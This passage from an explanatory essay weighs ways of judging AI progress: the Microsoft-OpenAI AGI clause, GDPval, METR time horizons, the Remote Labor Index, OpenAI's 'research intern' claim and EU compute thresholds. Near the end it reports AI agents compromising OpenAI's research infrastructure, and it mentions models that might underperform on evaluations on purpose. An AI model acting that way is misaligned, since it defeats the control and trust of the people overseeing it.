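The $100 billion condition is less precise than it looks, because profits depend on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. A narrow system that sold advertising extremely well might meet it, while a far more general system would not if its owner gave it away. Accountants can also agree on past profits more easily than on the profits a system could generate.

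The panel would have decided even without a precise criterion. It would also have reduced the conflict of interest that arises when one party to a contract can declare the event that changes its terms. But Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, notes that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members, and a different panel might have reached a different decision on the same evidence.

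In February 2026, the companies said that their definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The companies had replaced a test of achievement with fixed dates, which are far easier to apply but don't measure how capable the technology is.

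### Measures built on real work

A more practical approach is to give AI systems work that people do for pay. Three well-known measures do this in different ways.

**GDPval**, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks, such as legal briefs and engineering designs, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. Human graders from the same field agreed with one another only about 71% of the time.

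**Time horizons** come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete tasks, most of them in software. They then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h/t)))

where h is the time horizon and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks of about 48 minutes. A "four-hour" horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the model for four hours of work.

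In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from six to 98 hours. The estimate was so uncertain because METR had few tasks left that were difficult enough for the model. If the stopping criterion had been a horizon of 40 hours, no one could have told from this estimate whether the model met it.

**The Remote Labor Index**, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include architecture, animation and game development, and took people about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

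These first results appeared only a month after GDPval's but suggest a very different gap between AI and human performance. GDPval's tasks averaged about seven hours and came with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects were longer and often required several kinds of media. Neither percentage is a general estimate of how much work AI can do.

The figures are also for older models. Newer models perform better, but even those Hong assessed fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A system can do many separate tasks well and still not replace an employee, because employees also choose what to do next, remember past decisions and notice when instructions no longer make sense.

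### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a more limited goal than AGI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, said the company had met it. The post defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

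This definition is much narrower than outperforming people at most valuable work, but it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it can receive. In the six months before the announcement, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. One observer could reasonably say that this fits the definition, since human interns also need help, while another could say that a system needing so much help has not carried out the tasks.

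Other evidence in the announcement measured use instead of success. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. High use suggests that researchers found the agents helpful, but two days of agent work on a failed experiment add as much activity as two days on a successful one.

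Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. Fortune (2026) also notes that the company met the goal by its own metrics. The result may still be right, but an outsider would need the tasks and the grading rules to check it.

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain. The success rate is 57% without the uncertain tasks, but the rate for all 100 could be from 40% to 70%.

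The Information reported a different test of the same goal. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. His preference is some evidence of the model's usefulness, including its speed and convenience, but a researcher with different work might choose the human. The test also leaves out one purpose of an internship, which is to train future researchers.

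### What does the average hide?

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

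An average like this depends on which tasks people give the agents. If those were the only two kinds of task, an average of 46% would mean that about 39% of the tasks were monitoring. Raising that share to 60% would lift the average to 57%, even if the agents did not improve at either kind of task.

The average can also fall while agents improve, because researchers may hand over harder work as they gain confidence:

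| | Easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80 | 50% | 20 | 10% | 42% |
| Later | 40 | 60% | 60 | 20% | 36% |

A second problem is that research projects need several kinds of work. If a project needed one monitoring task and one piece of serving code, and success on each were independent, agents would complete both without help only about 20% of the time. People would still have to write most of the serving code, however good the agents became at monitoring. OpenAI likewise says that as research automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of people's time and become the main bottlenecks.

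A company could make such a finish line easier to judge by fixing the details in advance. For example, it might require agents to complete at least half of a hidden set of two-day tasks in every major category, with at most one intervention per task, and have outside researchers grade the results. People could still object to the 50% threshold, but they would be much more likely to agree on whether the agents had met it.

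OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system will be harder to judge, because it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking, while an experiment can show within days whether an answer is right.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers also need a way to identify highly capable general-purpose systems. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit every definition of AGI was "simply impossible". The European Union's AI Act avoids the term AGI and uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a stand-in for general capability.

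The Act has two main levels. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

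By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the upper threshold. Doubling the data to 30 trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.26 × 10²⁵ and put the model above the threshold.

Compute has two advantages over a test of ability. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and they can't easily lower it by making the model perform badly in an evaluation. Observers with access to the training records should reach similar totals, although they may disagree about which preparatory work to include. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, though the relationship is far from exact.

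In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker criticised such limits, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²³ after five years. A smaller model can also gain ability by learning from a larger one's answers or by reasoning for longer during use. A specialised biology model could be dangerous with much less training compute than a general assistant.

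The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. The Act works partly in this way. A developer can argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations doesn't have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves. An error therefore matters less than it would if models above the threshold were automatically banned, though regulators still have to notice dangerous models that fall below it.

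The threshold is a reasonable trigger for further checks but a poor measure of success, because a developer could cross it with a badly designed training run that produced a useless model.

### Useful enough and safe enough

An AI system can be useful long before it is reliable. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt is right, the person saves two hours. If it is wrong, they have lost an hour and must do the task themselves. Delegating saves time on average when

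chance of success > (time to check) / (time to do the task)

which here is one-third. At a success rate of 79%, the task takes an average of about 1.6 hours of human time. At 25%, it takes 3.25 hours, so the person would do better without the AI. If checking took only 20 minutes, even the 25% system would save time. The same model can therefore be good enough for one user and not for another, without any general finish line.

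This calculation assumes that the check catches every error and that a failure only wastes time. Neither assumption is safe when deciding whether to release a model. If people use a system a billion times a day and it causes serious harm once in ten million uses, there will be about 100 such cases a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million representative trials without a serious failure. A high average score gives almost no evidence about events this rare, or about what happens when someone tries to misuse the system.

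Greater ability can also make a model less safe to release. A model that is better at finding security flaws is more useful both to the people who fix them and to criminals. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards as dangerous capabilities increase.

OpenAI faced both decisions in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used in training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure environments. It launched the model less than a month later, and three days after that announced it had built its research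 intern.

The restrictions slowed work on Astra, but not research as a whole. In the week after August 7, OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Restricting one model can free computing power for others, so someone who wants to slow AI development in general would have to look at the total.

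The company can wait for more data before declaring success if observers disagree about whether a research intern succeeds often enough. But when they disagree about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, waiting for agreement before adding safeguards could be dangerous. OpenAI restricted Astra on only preliminary evidence of a critical capability, but a claim that a system is safe should require much stronger evidence.
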